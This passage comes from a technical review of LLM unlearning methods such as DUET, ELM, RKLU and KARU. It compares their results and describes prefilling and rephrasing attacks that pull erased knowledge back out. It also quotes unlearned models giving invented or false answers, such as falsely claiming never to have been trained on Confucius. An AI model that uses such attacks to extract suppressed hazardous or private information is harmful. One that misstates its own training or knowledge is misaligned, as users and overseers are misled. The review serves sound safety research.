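Zhong and colleagues attribute the worse result at 5,000 to uninformative tokens. The formula supports this explanation because it gives every listed token equal weight. A token with a probability of one in a million counts as much as the teacher's first choice, whereas KL would give it almost no weight. The result in the top row is more surprising, because matching a single token removed as much as matching a thousand, although that loss never directly lowers the remembered answer's logits. Raising the logit of a refusal's first word seems to be enough to change the reply.

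The same loss also preserves other knowledge. Zhong and colleagues mix the unrelated questions into each training batch and give the teacher the same instruction before each one. An instruction to forget Harry Potter should not change the teacher's answer about the capital of France, so its logits should stay close to the original model's. The method therefore needs no separate retain loss and no weight to balance two losses. Without the unrelated questions, overlap on retained questions fell from 78.3 to 69.3 and MMLU from 61.5 to 55.2.

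Zhong and colleagues argue that a single loss works better than adding KL on the retained questions, but their two tests of the KL version gave different results. In one, the model forgot the novels about as well as with DUET (6.2) but retained less other knowledge. In the other, it retained slightly more but barely forgot the novels (30.3).

### How much DUET forgot

On Harry Potter, DUET came close to its own teacher:

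| Method | Overlap, forget questions | Overlap, retained questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.0 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Prompted teacher | 4.5 | 80.1 | 61.5 |
| DUET | 6.0 | 78.3 | 61.5 |
| FLAT (trains toward a template refusal) | 0.6 | 58.3 | 58.9 |
| UNDIAL | 29.1 | 73.9 | 58.1 |
| Negative preference optimization with KL | 33.6 | 80.3 | 59.5 |

On the WMDP questions, DUET lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 63.7 to 29.4 and its cybersecurity score from 43.7 to 26.6, where guessing gives 25. ELM had lowered the same model's scores to 29.7 and 27.2. The two papers used different samples of questions, so these small differences are weak evidence that DUET removes more knowledge.

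Results on other models were weaker. Mistral-7B's overlap on the Harry Potter questions fell only from 50.4 to 24.6, and a small Qwen model's fell from 31.9 to 16.7. Rephrasing the questions as academic research or fan fiction drew out the forgotten information in 36 percent of attempts, about the same rate as for FLAT.

DUET has no suppression strength to tune, but its results depend on the wording of the instruction. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 refine the wording over several rounds. A short instruction not to answer questions about Harry Potter left the student at 10.1. An instruction to refuse every question left it at 25.6 and cut the overlap on retained questions to 50.5.

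### Adding the student's own top tokens

Three months later, *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (Zhong, Liu and Zhu, 2026) presented a version with a second list. The method is meant to produce a model that also keeps its knowledge of neighbouring topics, such as *Fantastic Beasts*, and withstands prefilling attacks. In these attacks, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, for example "Sure, here are the detailed responses", and lets the model continue.

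They gave the teacher a separate instruction for each goal and had it reason step by step. They also rewrote all the training data as questions and answers, because in mixed formats the three goals produced training updates that had almost nothing in common. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i \in C_K^{T}} \ell\big(z_i^{S} - z_i^{T}\big) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{j \in C_K^{S}} \ell\big(z_j^{S} - z_j^{T}\big)$$

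where $C_K^{T}$ is the teacher's list of top tokens, $C_K^{S}$ is the student's, and $\alpha$ is now the weight of the second sum. The first sum is DUET's loss.

The paper describes the second sum as suppressing the student's undesirable tokens, but it has the same formula as the first, and both pull the student toward the teacher's logits. The second sum therefore lowers a remembered answer only as far as the instruction lowered it in the teacher, and if the prompted model still gives "Ron" a high logit, the student is trained to do the same. At the start of training, the student is identical to the original model, so the gap $z_j^S - z_j^T$ is the difference between the unprompted and prompted logits. The method therefore still involves a subtraction, with a strength of 1 and no second trained model.

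On the Harry Potter questions, the method came close to an ideal teacher that always receives the right instruction:

| Method | Forget | General knowledge | Neighbouring topics | Prefilling success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 | 84.3 | 57.3 | 70.5 | 60.8 |
| Teacher with all instructions joined | 6.2 | 60.9 | 26.8 | 13.5 | 60.3 |
| DUET with that teacher | 3.2 | 71.3 | 26.8 | 39.5 | 49.9 |
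| Bidirectional | 2.7 | 78.1 | 58.5 | 12.5 | 59.2 |
| Teacher with the right instruction each time | 2.1 | 80.1 | 58.5 | 6.7 | 60.7 |

The DUET row understates how well DUET works, because its student learned from a teacher that performed worse under the joined instructions. An ablation that changes only the loss gives a fairer comparison. With DUET's single sum, the forget score was 3.2, general knowledge 74.0, neighbouring topics 57.6 and prefilling success 12.5. So the second sum improved forgetting by half a point, did nothing against prefilling, and made its largest gain, four points, in general knowledge. The second sum's effect on questions about retained knowledge explains these results better than the explicit suppression of tokens the student is confident about, which is the explanation Zhong and colleagues give. On those questions, the second sum moves any token that has wrongly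 risen to the top of the student's list back to the teacher's value.

Replacing raw logits with rescaled probabilities raised prefilling success from 12.5 to 23.5 percent and the forget score from 2.7 to 3.9, though the general knowledge score improved to 82.3. That agrees with Khanbayov and Kurban's warning that a rescaled loss does not constrain tokens outside the list.

On cybersecurity questions, the bidirectional method lowered the forget score from 68.5 to 8.1 and prefilling success from 60.7 to 5.1 percent. It also lowered accuracy on neighbouring topics from 96.3 to 88.8, while DUET with the joined instructions kept it at 95.3.

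### A remembered answer just outside the list

The three prompt-based designs treat a remembered answer differently when it falls just below the teacher's top $K$. Suppose the teacher's thousandth-highest logit is 4, and the instruction has lowered "Hermione" to 6 and "Ron" to 3. "Hermione" is on the list and "Ron" just misses it. With invented logits, a student that matched its targets exactly would end up here:

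| Token | Student at the start | Teacher | DUET | Bidirectional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 20 | 3 | 20 | 3 |
| Hermione | 19 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Unfortunately | 10 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| None | 8 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Under DUET, "Ron" keeps its old logit and has a probability of 0.87, although the instruction lowered its logit more than any other token's. Under the bidirectional loss, the second sum pulls the logit for "Ron" down to 3, but only while "Ron" remains among the student's top thousand tokens.

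ELM isn't limited to a list of tokens, so it suppresses "Ron" at any rank if the expert prompt makes that name more likely than the novice prompt does. However, its exponent also magnifies noise in the tens of thousands of tokens that DUET ignores.

A real student is unlikely to behave as badly as the DUET column suggests. All its logits come from one internal state, so lowering the logit for "Hermione" probably lowers the one for "Ron" too. This isn't guaranteed, because 1,000 logits are too few to determine all 3,072 numbers in Llama-3.2-3B's internal state. Khanbayov and Kurban report one comparison that favours the second list. In ordinary distillation, the gap between the student's and the teacher's probability outside the list was 0.200 when the list combined both models' top tokens, and 0.327 when it came from the teacher alone.

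### The case for and against subtracting

The main argument for subtraction is that an instruction may not lower the answer's probability enough. Suppose the model gives an answer a probability of 0.97 and the instruction lowers its logit by 3 relative to everything else. The prompted teacher then gives the answer a probability of 0.62, and a student that copies the teacher perfectly will usually still give the answer. Doubling the contrast lowers the probability to 0.07.

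Pang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF-OPD*, found this weakness in real models. They had the original model answer questions about TOFU's invented authors, then measured how much a privacy instruction lowered the log-probability of each token in its answer. In their example, the instruction greatly lowered the log-probability of the first token but had little effect on later ones, because each true word already in the answer made the next one more likely. With prompting, Llama2-7B's answers on TOFU had an overlap of 0.59 with the true answers, compared with 0.41 for the retrained model.

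To fix this, they strengthened the teacher instead of subtracting. They briefly trained it on synthetic refusals until the instruction lowered the answer's log-probability by an average of more than 1 per token, both over the whole answer and over its second half. Then the student wrote its own replies and learned from the teacher at every token. The overlap fell to 0.003, compared with 0.04 for forward KL and 0.74 for reverse KL without the extra training. *CUSE* (2026) uses a similar frozen, prompted teacher for models that handle both images and text, with separate contexts for forgetting and retaining.

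Pang and colleagues also tried DUET's shortcut of training on only the first token, using a teacher they had not strengthened. The overlap stayed at 0.45 with forward KL and 0.92 with reverse KL. Zhong and colleagues had found that the shortcut worked better on Harry Potter, where training on the whole reply at the same learning rate produced no more forgetting and lowered MMLU from 61.5 to 55.9. One likely reason for the difference is that TOFU's answers restate the question. "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City" opens with a name the user has already supplied, so the first token reveals none of the answer. A student that starts this sentence has not been trained to avoid finishing it.

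The main argument against subtraction is that it can make text less fluent. A prompted teacher's prediction is one the model actually makes, so it tends to lead to readable sentences. Subtraction with a large multiplier can produce a distribution that no version of the model would produce. Gandikota and colleagues suspect that ELM's change to the probabilities is sometimes too aggressive, and Zephyr's replies broke down without a separate fluency loss. The problem was much smaller in larger models, where leaving out that loss raised reverse perplexity from 2.8 to 4.3 on Llama-3-70B and from 3.2 to 5.1 on Qwen2.5-32B.

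Direct comparisons are few. DUET did far better than UNDIAL, but UNDIAL has no contrast between two predictions. The closest match is Pang and colleagues' test on MUSE's news articles, which includes the benchmark's version of the 2023 subtraction:

| Method | Recitation | Questions, forget set | Questions, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
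| 2023 subtraction, MUSE version | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 |
| LEAF-OPD | 5.2 | 25.6 | 32.5 |

The prompted teacher scored about four points higher on the knowledge it should keep, but subtraction came much closer to the retrained model on recitation. Both lost more than 40 percent of the original score on retained questions. The subtraction's scores on questions are identical to those in the original MUSE paper of 2024, so Pang and colleagues probably copied them and did not tune the method again. That version also trained no student, so it is a poor substitute for a subtracted teacher. None of these papers directly tests the choice between prompting and subtracting by keeping the instruction fixed and varying only the strength of the contrast.

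## Whether the replacement text reads as ignorance

The scores for subtracted and prompted teachers mostly measure what a student no longer writes. The student still has to write something when a user asks about the forgotten subject. Most of the researchers describe their goal as a model that never learned the material, but they differ on how that model should answer questions about it.

### Five ways of not knowing a birthplace

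TOFU includes an invented author named Hina Ameen, whose birthplace in the training data is Karachi. Suppose a developer makes a model forget her, and a user then asks where she was born. Each outcome in the table below would count as a success under some method. The table includes one new method, KARU, from *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026). KARU trains a model by rewarding and penalising individual tokens in its replies. It adds a second term, logit flattening, that spreads out the model's predictions where it is about to state a fact.

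| Standard | What the user should get | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | The answer of a model trained without this author, with the same probabilities | TOFU's forget quality, Divergence Decoding |
| Plausible wrong answer | Another city | The 2023 method, RKLU |
| Novice's voice | The reply of someone new to the subject | ELM |
| Spread-out distribution | No city much likelier than the others | KARU's logit flattening |
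| Admission | A statement that the model doesn't know | The rule that Liu and colleagues set, KARU's rewards |

Eldan and Russinovich's 2023 method could appear in two rows. They define their objective as approximating a model retrained without the forget set, but their examples of success are ordinary continuations, such as "art" or "the sciences" after "Harry Potter studies". Wang and colleagues also want the student to behave like a retrained model. Their ideal student can't recall the city but still understands that the answer should be a city. A student has forgotten too much if it answers with something other than a city, and too little if it gives the true city with small variations.

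These standards can conflict. A retrained TOFU model has learned to answer questions about other authors in full sentences, so it will probably name a city for an author it has never seen. That answer meets the first two standards, but Liu and colleagues would count it as a fabrication. A model that says it doesn't know would satisfy Liu and colleagues but differ from the retrained model.

### What the 2023 model made up

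Eldan and Russinovich published some of the student's completions beside the original model's. The student does well when the prompt begins a story. After "he saw that his best friends," the original continues with Ron and Hermione, and the student with Sarah and Emily. After "Ron and Hermione went," the student continues with a trip to the park to play basketball. Someone who had never read the novels could have written either of the student's continuations, and neither misleads anybody, because the text is fiction.

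When the prompt mentions a Defense against the Dark Arts class, the student model still writes about magic. It describes a scar that glows with a faint blue light, though on a hand instead of a forehead. But a writer who knew nothing about Harry Potter would also expect magic in a class with that name. A fantasy theme in the reply is evidence of memory only if the prompt didn't suggest it.

Factual questions are more difficult. When asked who Harry Potter is, the student answers that he is "a British actor, writer, and director". When a prompt lists Snape among the characters from Harry Potter, the student says he is from *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*, an American television comedy. When asked where someone could study the Dark Arts, it suggests an academy of that name. All three answers are invented, and the first reads like a short biography of a stranger. Name swapping may explain that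 biography, because the teacher's predictions come from text about someone called Jon, and a language model asked about an unfamiliar Jon is likely to produce a typical biography.

Whether a retrained model would give the same answer depends on how much text the developer removes. If only the novels were removed, the training data would still contain film reviews, news reports and interviews with the author, and the retrained model would identify Harry Potter as a fictional wizard. By that standard, "British actor" shows too little knowledge. But Eldan and Russinovich's forget set also included encyclopedia-style entries, so they evidently wanted the model to forget the character as well as the novels' text. A model trained on text that never mentioned the name might well make up a biography, but a user who asked the question would still get a false answer.

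### ELM's novice

Gandikota and colleagues printed several long replies from their ELM model, including one to a question about the role of an Epstein–Barr virus protein in cancer. The original model's reply explains what the protein does in infected cells. The ELM model's reply starts with a suggestion to turn to something more fun, followed by the line "does the novice writer really not know the connection to EBV", and then moves on to computer viruses, television and a video game.

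Both habits probably come from the training text. The stock remark that Gandikota and colleagues added for the fluency loss includes the word "fun", which appears in several of the published replies. The "novice writer" resembles the wording of one of the prompts, which describes a text "written by a novice with no knowledge of bioweapons".

The formula makes this kind of borrowing likely. Language models often repeat words from their context, so a word in the novice prompt tends to be more probable after that prompt than after the expert one. Suppose "novice" has a probability of 0.002 after the novice prompt and 0.0001 after the expert prompt. The ratio is 20, and at a strength of 2 the formula multiplies the word's weight by 400. The formula therefore favours text about novices as well as text that sounds like a novice wrote it. The student isn't given the prompts, but it trains on text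 generated with them, so the word can still appear in its replies. Gandikota and colleagues don't comment on the phrase, and this explanation is an inference from their method.

A real novice would not normally describe themselves as one in the third person, or know which questions are dangerous. The ELM model's reply to the cybersecurity question about Metasploit refers to a "hazardous topic" and then switches to the voice of a beginner who can't write a working line of code. The beginner is learning Ruby, which the question doesn't mention. Metasploit's modules are written in Ruby, which a true beginner probably wouldn't know. This detail is harmless, but it shows that text can sound ignorant and still draw on the erased knowledge.

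Other replies are more convincing. When asked about an infection that can relapse after treatment, the model produces a monologue about herpes, alcohol and twelve-step programmes. It seems to take "relapse" in its everyday sense, as a person without medical training might. However, its reply to a question about virus genetics is a page of joke quotations, which reveals no knowledge of the subject but doesn't read like a person trying to answer.

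The model's manner hardly changes on other subjects. Asked how to teach a biology class, it opens with the same sentence as the original model and gives a similar numbered list. The ELM model's recipe for chocolate cake is the same as the original's, with a cup of chocolate chips added. The abrupt change of manner on viruses and break-ins therefore shows which subjects the developer erased.

### Why predictable text can still contain the answer

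Written out, the reverse perplexity of a student's reply is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_{\text{judge}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the reply, and the judge is the separate model that scores it. The formula depends only on how well the judge predicts the reply, and a judge that knows the subject predicts a true fact better than an invented one. For example, suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.5 to each of the first nine tokens in a ten-token reply, and the tenth token names the answer. If the answer is true, the judge might give that token a probability of 0.9, and the perplexity is 1.9. If the answer is an honest wrong guess with a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is 3.7, so the reply that reveals the true answer gets the better score.

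The Harry Potter results also show that a model can write fluently without having forgotten the material. Eldan and Russinovich's released model matched ELM on reverse perplexity but answered far more questions about the books correctly.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replies to questions about hazardous subjects had a reverse perplexity of 3.0 after erasure with RMU and 3.5 after RepNoise, both below the original model's 3.6. Yet these two models still scored 46.2 and 59.9 on the biology questions. ELM lowered the score to 32.2, but its replies had a perplexity of 7.4. A model that still knows the answers can therefore easily achieve a low perplexity.

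### The missing city

Wang and colleagues tested several unlearned models on Hina Ameen's birthplace, in the TOFU setting where the model forgets 5 percent of the authors. They asked each model directly where she was born, then gave it the start of a sentence about her birth and recorded its five most likely completions. They recorded five because someone trying to extract personal information can try more than once.

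| Method | Direct answer | Five most likely completions |
|---|---|---|
| Training to answer "I don't know" | Unable to answer | karachi, Karachi, Islamabad, Kuwait, Delhi |
| Negative preference optimization | Aden, Yemen | Auckland, Karachi, Rami, Islamabad, Khirabad |
| Task arithmetic | Lahore, Pakistan | Karachi, Lahore, Peshwar, hometown, Amritsar |
| Subtracted teacher, forward KL | Kashmir, Pakistan | Lahore, Islamabad, Karachi, Peshawar, Gujranwala |
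| Subtracted teacher, reverse KL (RKLU) | Lahore | Lahore, Islamabad, Multan, Faisalabad, Abbottabad |

The first row shows the weakness of training a model to refuse. The model declined the direct question, but Karachi, the correct answer, took the first two places when the sentence was under way. Of the tested methods, only RKLU and gradient ascent kept Karachi off the list, and gradient ascent did so by producing fragments such as "AG" and "Avenue". RKLU's list contains only Pakistani cities, which fits Wang and colleagues' ideal of a model that understands the question but can't recall the answer.

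The list is less convincing as a picture of ignorance. Someone who knew only that the author was Pakistani would probably guess Karachi, the country's largest city, or Lahore first, and would be unlikely to think of the much smaller Abbottabad before Karachi. RKLU seems to have pushed the true answer below the probability that an uninformed guesser would give it. This is an inference from one example, and Wang and colleagues don't list the retrained model's five completions for comparison. Karachi might also have been sixth on RKLU's list. The forward-KL student, which ranks Karachi third, looks more like the uninformed guesser, but a reader can't tell from its list whether Karachi is a guess or a memory.

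The teacher's formula could easily produce this result. Suppose the original model's logit for Karachi is 6 higher than its logit for Lahore, and the extra training raises only Karachi's. With $\alpha = 8$, a rise of 0.75 makes the two cities equally likely, which might be about right for an uninformed guess. A rise of 1 puts Karachi 2 logits behind, odds of about one to seven, and a rise of 1.5 puts it 6 behind, odds of about one to four hundred. The formula doesn't depend on how likely Karachi would be for an unknown Pakistani author, so nothing keeps Karachi from falling below that level.

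RKLU's forget quality in this setting was 0.79, so the test found no significant difference from the retrained model. This is compatible with the missing city for two reasons. The first is that the truth ratio corrects for answer length. If the model gives "Karachi" a hundredth of the probability it should, and the answer has ten tokens, the length-corrected probability falls only by a factor of $100^{1/10}$, or about 1.6.

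The test also ignores which question each truth ratio belongs to. If the retrained model has a ratio of 0.8 on one question and 1.2 on another, and the unlearned model has them the other way round, the test finds no difference because the two sets of ratios are the same. A high forget quality is therefore good evidence about the authors as a group, but a reader can still sometimes tell from a single question that a model was unlearned rather than retrained.

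Wang and colleagues call for more robust metrics and say that dealing with invented answers is beyond the scope of their work. RKLU's direct answer, that Ameen was born in Lahore, is one of these.

### When an estimate falls too low

Merchant and Levy warn about the same overshoot when investors test trading strategies on past data, where the probability itself matters. The model should use only what people knew at the time, so one that has read about the 2008 financial crisis must forget it, or it will predict the crash with hindsight. In their example, if people at the time put the chance of a recession at 20 percent, a model that has forgotten too much would put it lower. The investor would then be testing the strategy with forecasts that understate the risk people saw at the time.

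Divergence Decoding's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the large model, with hindsight, gives a recession a probability of 0.95. A small model that has read about the crisis gives 0.90, and a small model that hasn't gives 0.20:

| Suppression strength | Probability of a recession |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 1.2 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.01 |

With these invented numbers, the right strength is 1.2. Other events would need different strengths, but the method applies a single $\alpha$ to everything, so some estimates will be too high and others too low, even if the average over all events is right.

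Merchant and Levy think overshooting is reasonable when the goal is to prevent toxic content. It could also be reasonable for laboratory instructions, since a developer has little reason to care whether the model is slightly worse than a novice at making a weapon. But for a private fact with a few possible values, a probability that is too low can itself be a clue.

### A rule against making things up

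Liu and colleagues set five criteria for forgetting a person. The model should give no correct information about the person, keep its other knowledge, write sensible replies, resist attacks designed to trick it into answering, and avoid fabrication. To meet the last criterion, the model must admit that it doesn't know. They measure this by having GPT-4 count the replies that indicate the information is unavailable, for example because the person doesn't exist or the model can't recall them. They chose this measure because a reply that doesn't decline either makes up information or leaks it.

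Their method met the rule without any training on refusals. The student trained only on Wikipedia pages about the people it had to forget, with a teacher that averaged the predictions for 20 replacement names. More than 90 percent of the student's answers to questions about these people then indicated that the information was unavailable.

Averaging over replacement names can make a refusal the most likely continuation even when it isn't for any single name. Suppose that for each of 20 replacement people, the model gives the true birthplace a probability of 0.70 and a phrase such as "an unknown place" a probability of 0.10. If the 20 towns are all different, each has an average probability of 0.035, so the phrase, still at 0.10, becomes the most likely continuation. The numbers are invented, but Liu and colleagues describe the same effect, with answers such as "I don't know" emerging as the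 average flattens the distribution.

They varied the number of names while keeping the rest of the method fixed, with 30 runs for each number. Both the teacher and the student fabricated less as the number of names rose, and the student's overall results varied less between runs.

On TOFU, however, the version with one replacement name matched the retrained model better than the version with several. Liu and colleagues found that averaging over more names made the student's predictions flatter, so true and altered facts had similar probabilities, while the retrained model's predictions had sharper peaks. A model that lacks a fact can still strongly prefer one wrong answer. Liu and colleagues treat the number of names as a way to choose between avoiding fabrication and resembling a retrained model.

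Liu and colleagues also point out an easily overlooked form of knowledge. A model that has never heard of an author shouldn't be able to complete the author's name. The 2023 method left tokens inside a name out of the training loss, so the student could still predict "Ameen" after "Hina". For TOFU, they had the teacher predict the surname after a different first name, and the student learned to give the real surname a low probability.

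### How certain a model is about facts it never learned

Xu and colleagues looked for a way to recognise ignorance without a retrained model. They had GPT-5.5 write 50 question-and-answer pairs about invented facts, which the model under test is unlikely to have seen, and compared them with 50 pairs about real ones. At the position where the answer states the fact, they recorded the model's whole prediction:

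| Measure | Real facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.42 | 3.96 |
| Probability of the most likely token | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the five most likely tokens together | 0.89 | 0.51 |

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. If the figures use natural logarithms, as Xu and colleagues' derivation does, an entropy of 1.42 equals that of an even choice among about four tokens, and 3.96 that of an even choice among about 52. They also tried the other measures in the table and found that entropy separated real from invented facts most reliably.

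Logit flattening turns this observation into a training term that rewards the student for higher entropy at each position where it writes a token carrying a forgotten fact. To save computation, Xu and colleagues calculate the entropy over only the 50 or 100 most likely tokens.

The findings on invented facts and on TOFU's retrained model can both be right. A model is much less certain about a fact it never learned than about one it memorised, but it still gives some tokens higher probability than others. The most likely token for an invented fact had an average probability of 0.25. The logit-flattening term, however, has no target entropy. Over 100 tokens, entropy can rise to 4.6, past the average of 3.96 for invented facts, and only the term's weight and the other parts of the training limit it. Stopping near 3.96, or at a separate value for each kind of question, would imitate ignorance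 better.

Entropy also doesn't depend on which tokens are likely. A distribution over Pakistani cities that leaves out Karachi can have the same entropy as one that includes it, so a student could match the entropy of a model that never learned the answer and still omit the right answer suspiciously often.

Flattening did help the model forget. On RWKU, a benchmark about real people, Xu and colleagues measured how much a model's replies overlapped with the true answers under prompts designed to trick it into revealing them. Adding the flattening term lowered this overlap from 39.0 to 26.8 in one training set-up and from 36.2 to 31.5 in the other. It also lowered the score on related knowledge that the model should keep, from 63.9 to 61.6 and from 70.4 to 65.3 respectively. Repeating the most vulnerable retained questions more often during training reversed this drop.

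KARU's replies mostly reflect its rewards rather than the flattening. On questions about the person to be forgotten, refusal tokens earn +1 and factual tokens earn −1. When asked where Stephen King was born, the model answers, "That is not something I was designed to know about Stephen King." When asked for the province where Confucius was born, it answers, "I have not been trained on information about Confucius." Human graders gave both replies five out of five.

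The replies are fluent and reveal no facts about either man, but they don't read as ignorance. The first implies that somebody decided what the model should know. The second is false, since the original model had learned about Confucius, and a model that had never encountered him would have no basis for reporting what its training data left out. KARU's predecessor, a method called RULE that rewards whole replies, produced a longer answer saying that Confucius was a Chinese philosopher and that the model knew little else about him. The graders gave it four out of five because it was repetitive. That answer is closer to what a person who vaguely remembered the name would say, although it reveals one fact.

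An admission of ignorance is easier to believe about an obscure person. Liu and colleagues chose lesser-known people for their tests and left out celebrities because facts about celebrities are spread over too many documents. A reader wouldn't suspect tampering if a model couldn't identify Wilhelm Wattenbach, a nineteenth-century historian, but would if it couldn't identify Confucius.

### Detecting unlearning from a model's answers

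An outsider who sees only a model's text can look for unlearning by comparing its answers on one topic with its answers on similar topics that nobody would have asked it to forget. They could ask about ten ancient philosophers and notice that the model has nothing to say about one of them. With ELM, they could ask about plant biology, medicine and viruses, and notice where the model starts making jokes. Ordinary safety training complicates this, because many models refuse questions about weapons without having forgotten anything, but it would not explain a refusal to name Confucius's birthplace.

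With access to the model's probabilities, an outsider could also use the missing city. Suppose that a quarter of comparable Pakistani authors were born in Karachi, and that the unlearned model drops the true birthplace from its top five 90 percent of the time. Suppose also that Karachi is missing for only 5 percent of the authors born elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, when Karachi is missing for a particular author, the chance that she was born there is

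$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.90}{0.25 \times 0.90 + 0.75 \times 0.05} = 0.86$$

The omission of Karachi raises the chance that the author was born there from 25 to 86 percent. If Karachi were also missing for half of the authors born elsewhere, the same calculation would give only 38 percent, so the test depends on how the model answers about other people. A retrained model could not be used to infer a birthplace this way, because where an unknown Pakistani author was born would not affect the list it gives for her.

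An outsider who already has the forgotten text can use a membership test like the one in MUSE. The missing-city test needs no copy of the text, but it needs a question with a short list of likely answers, so it would work for a birthplace or a parent's occupation and much less well for the plot of a novel. The percentages in the calculation are invented, and measuring the real ones would take many authors like Ameen and a retrained model for comparison.
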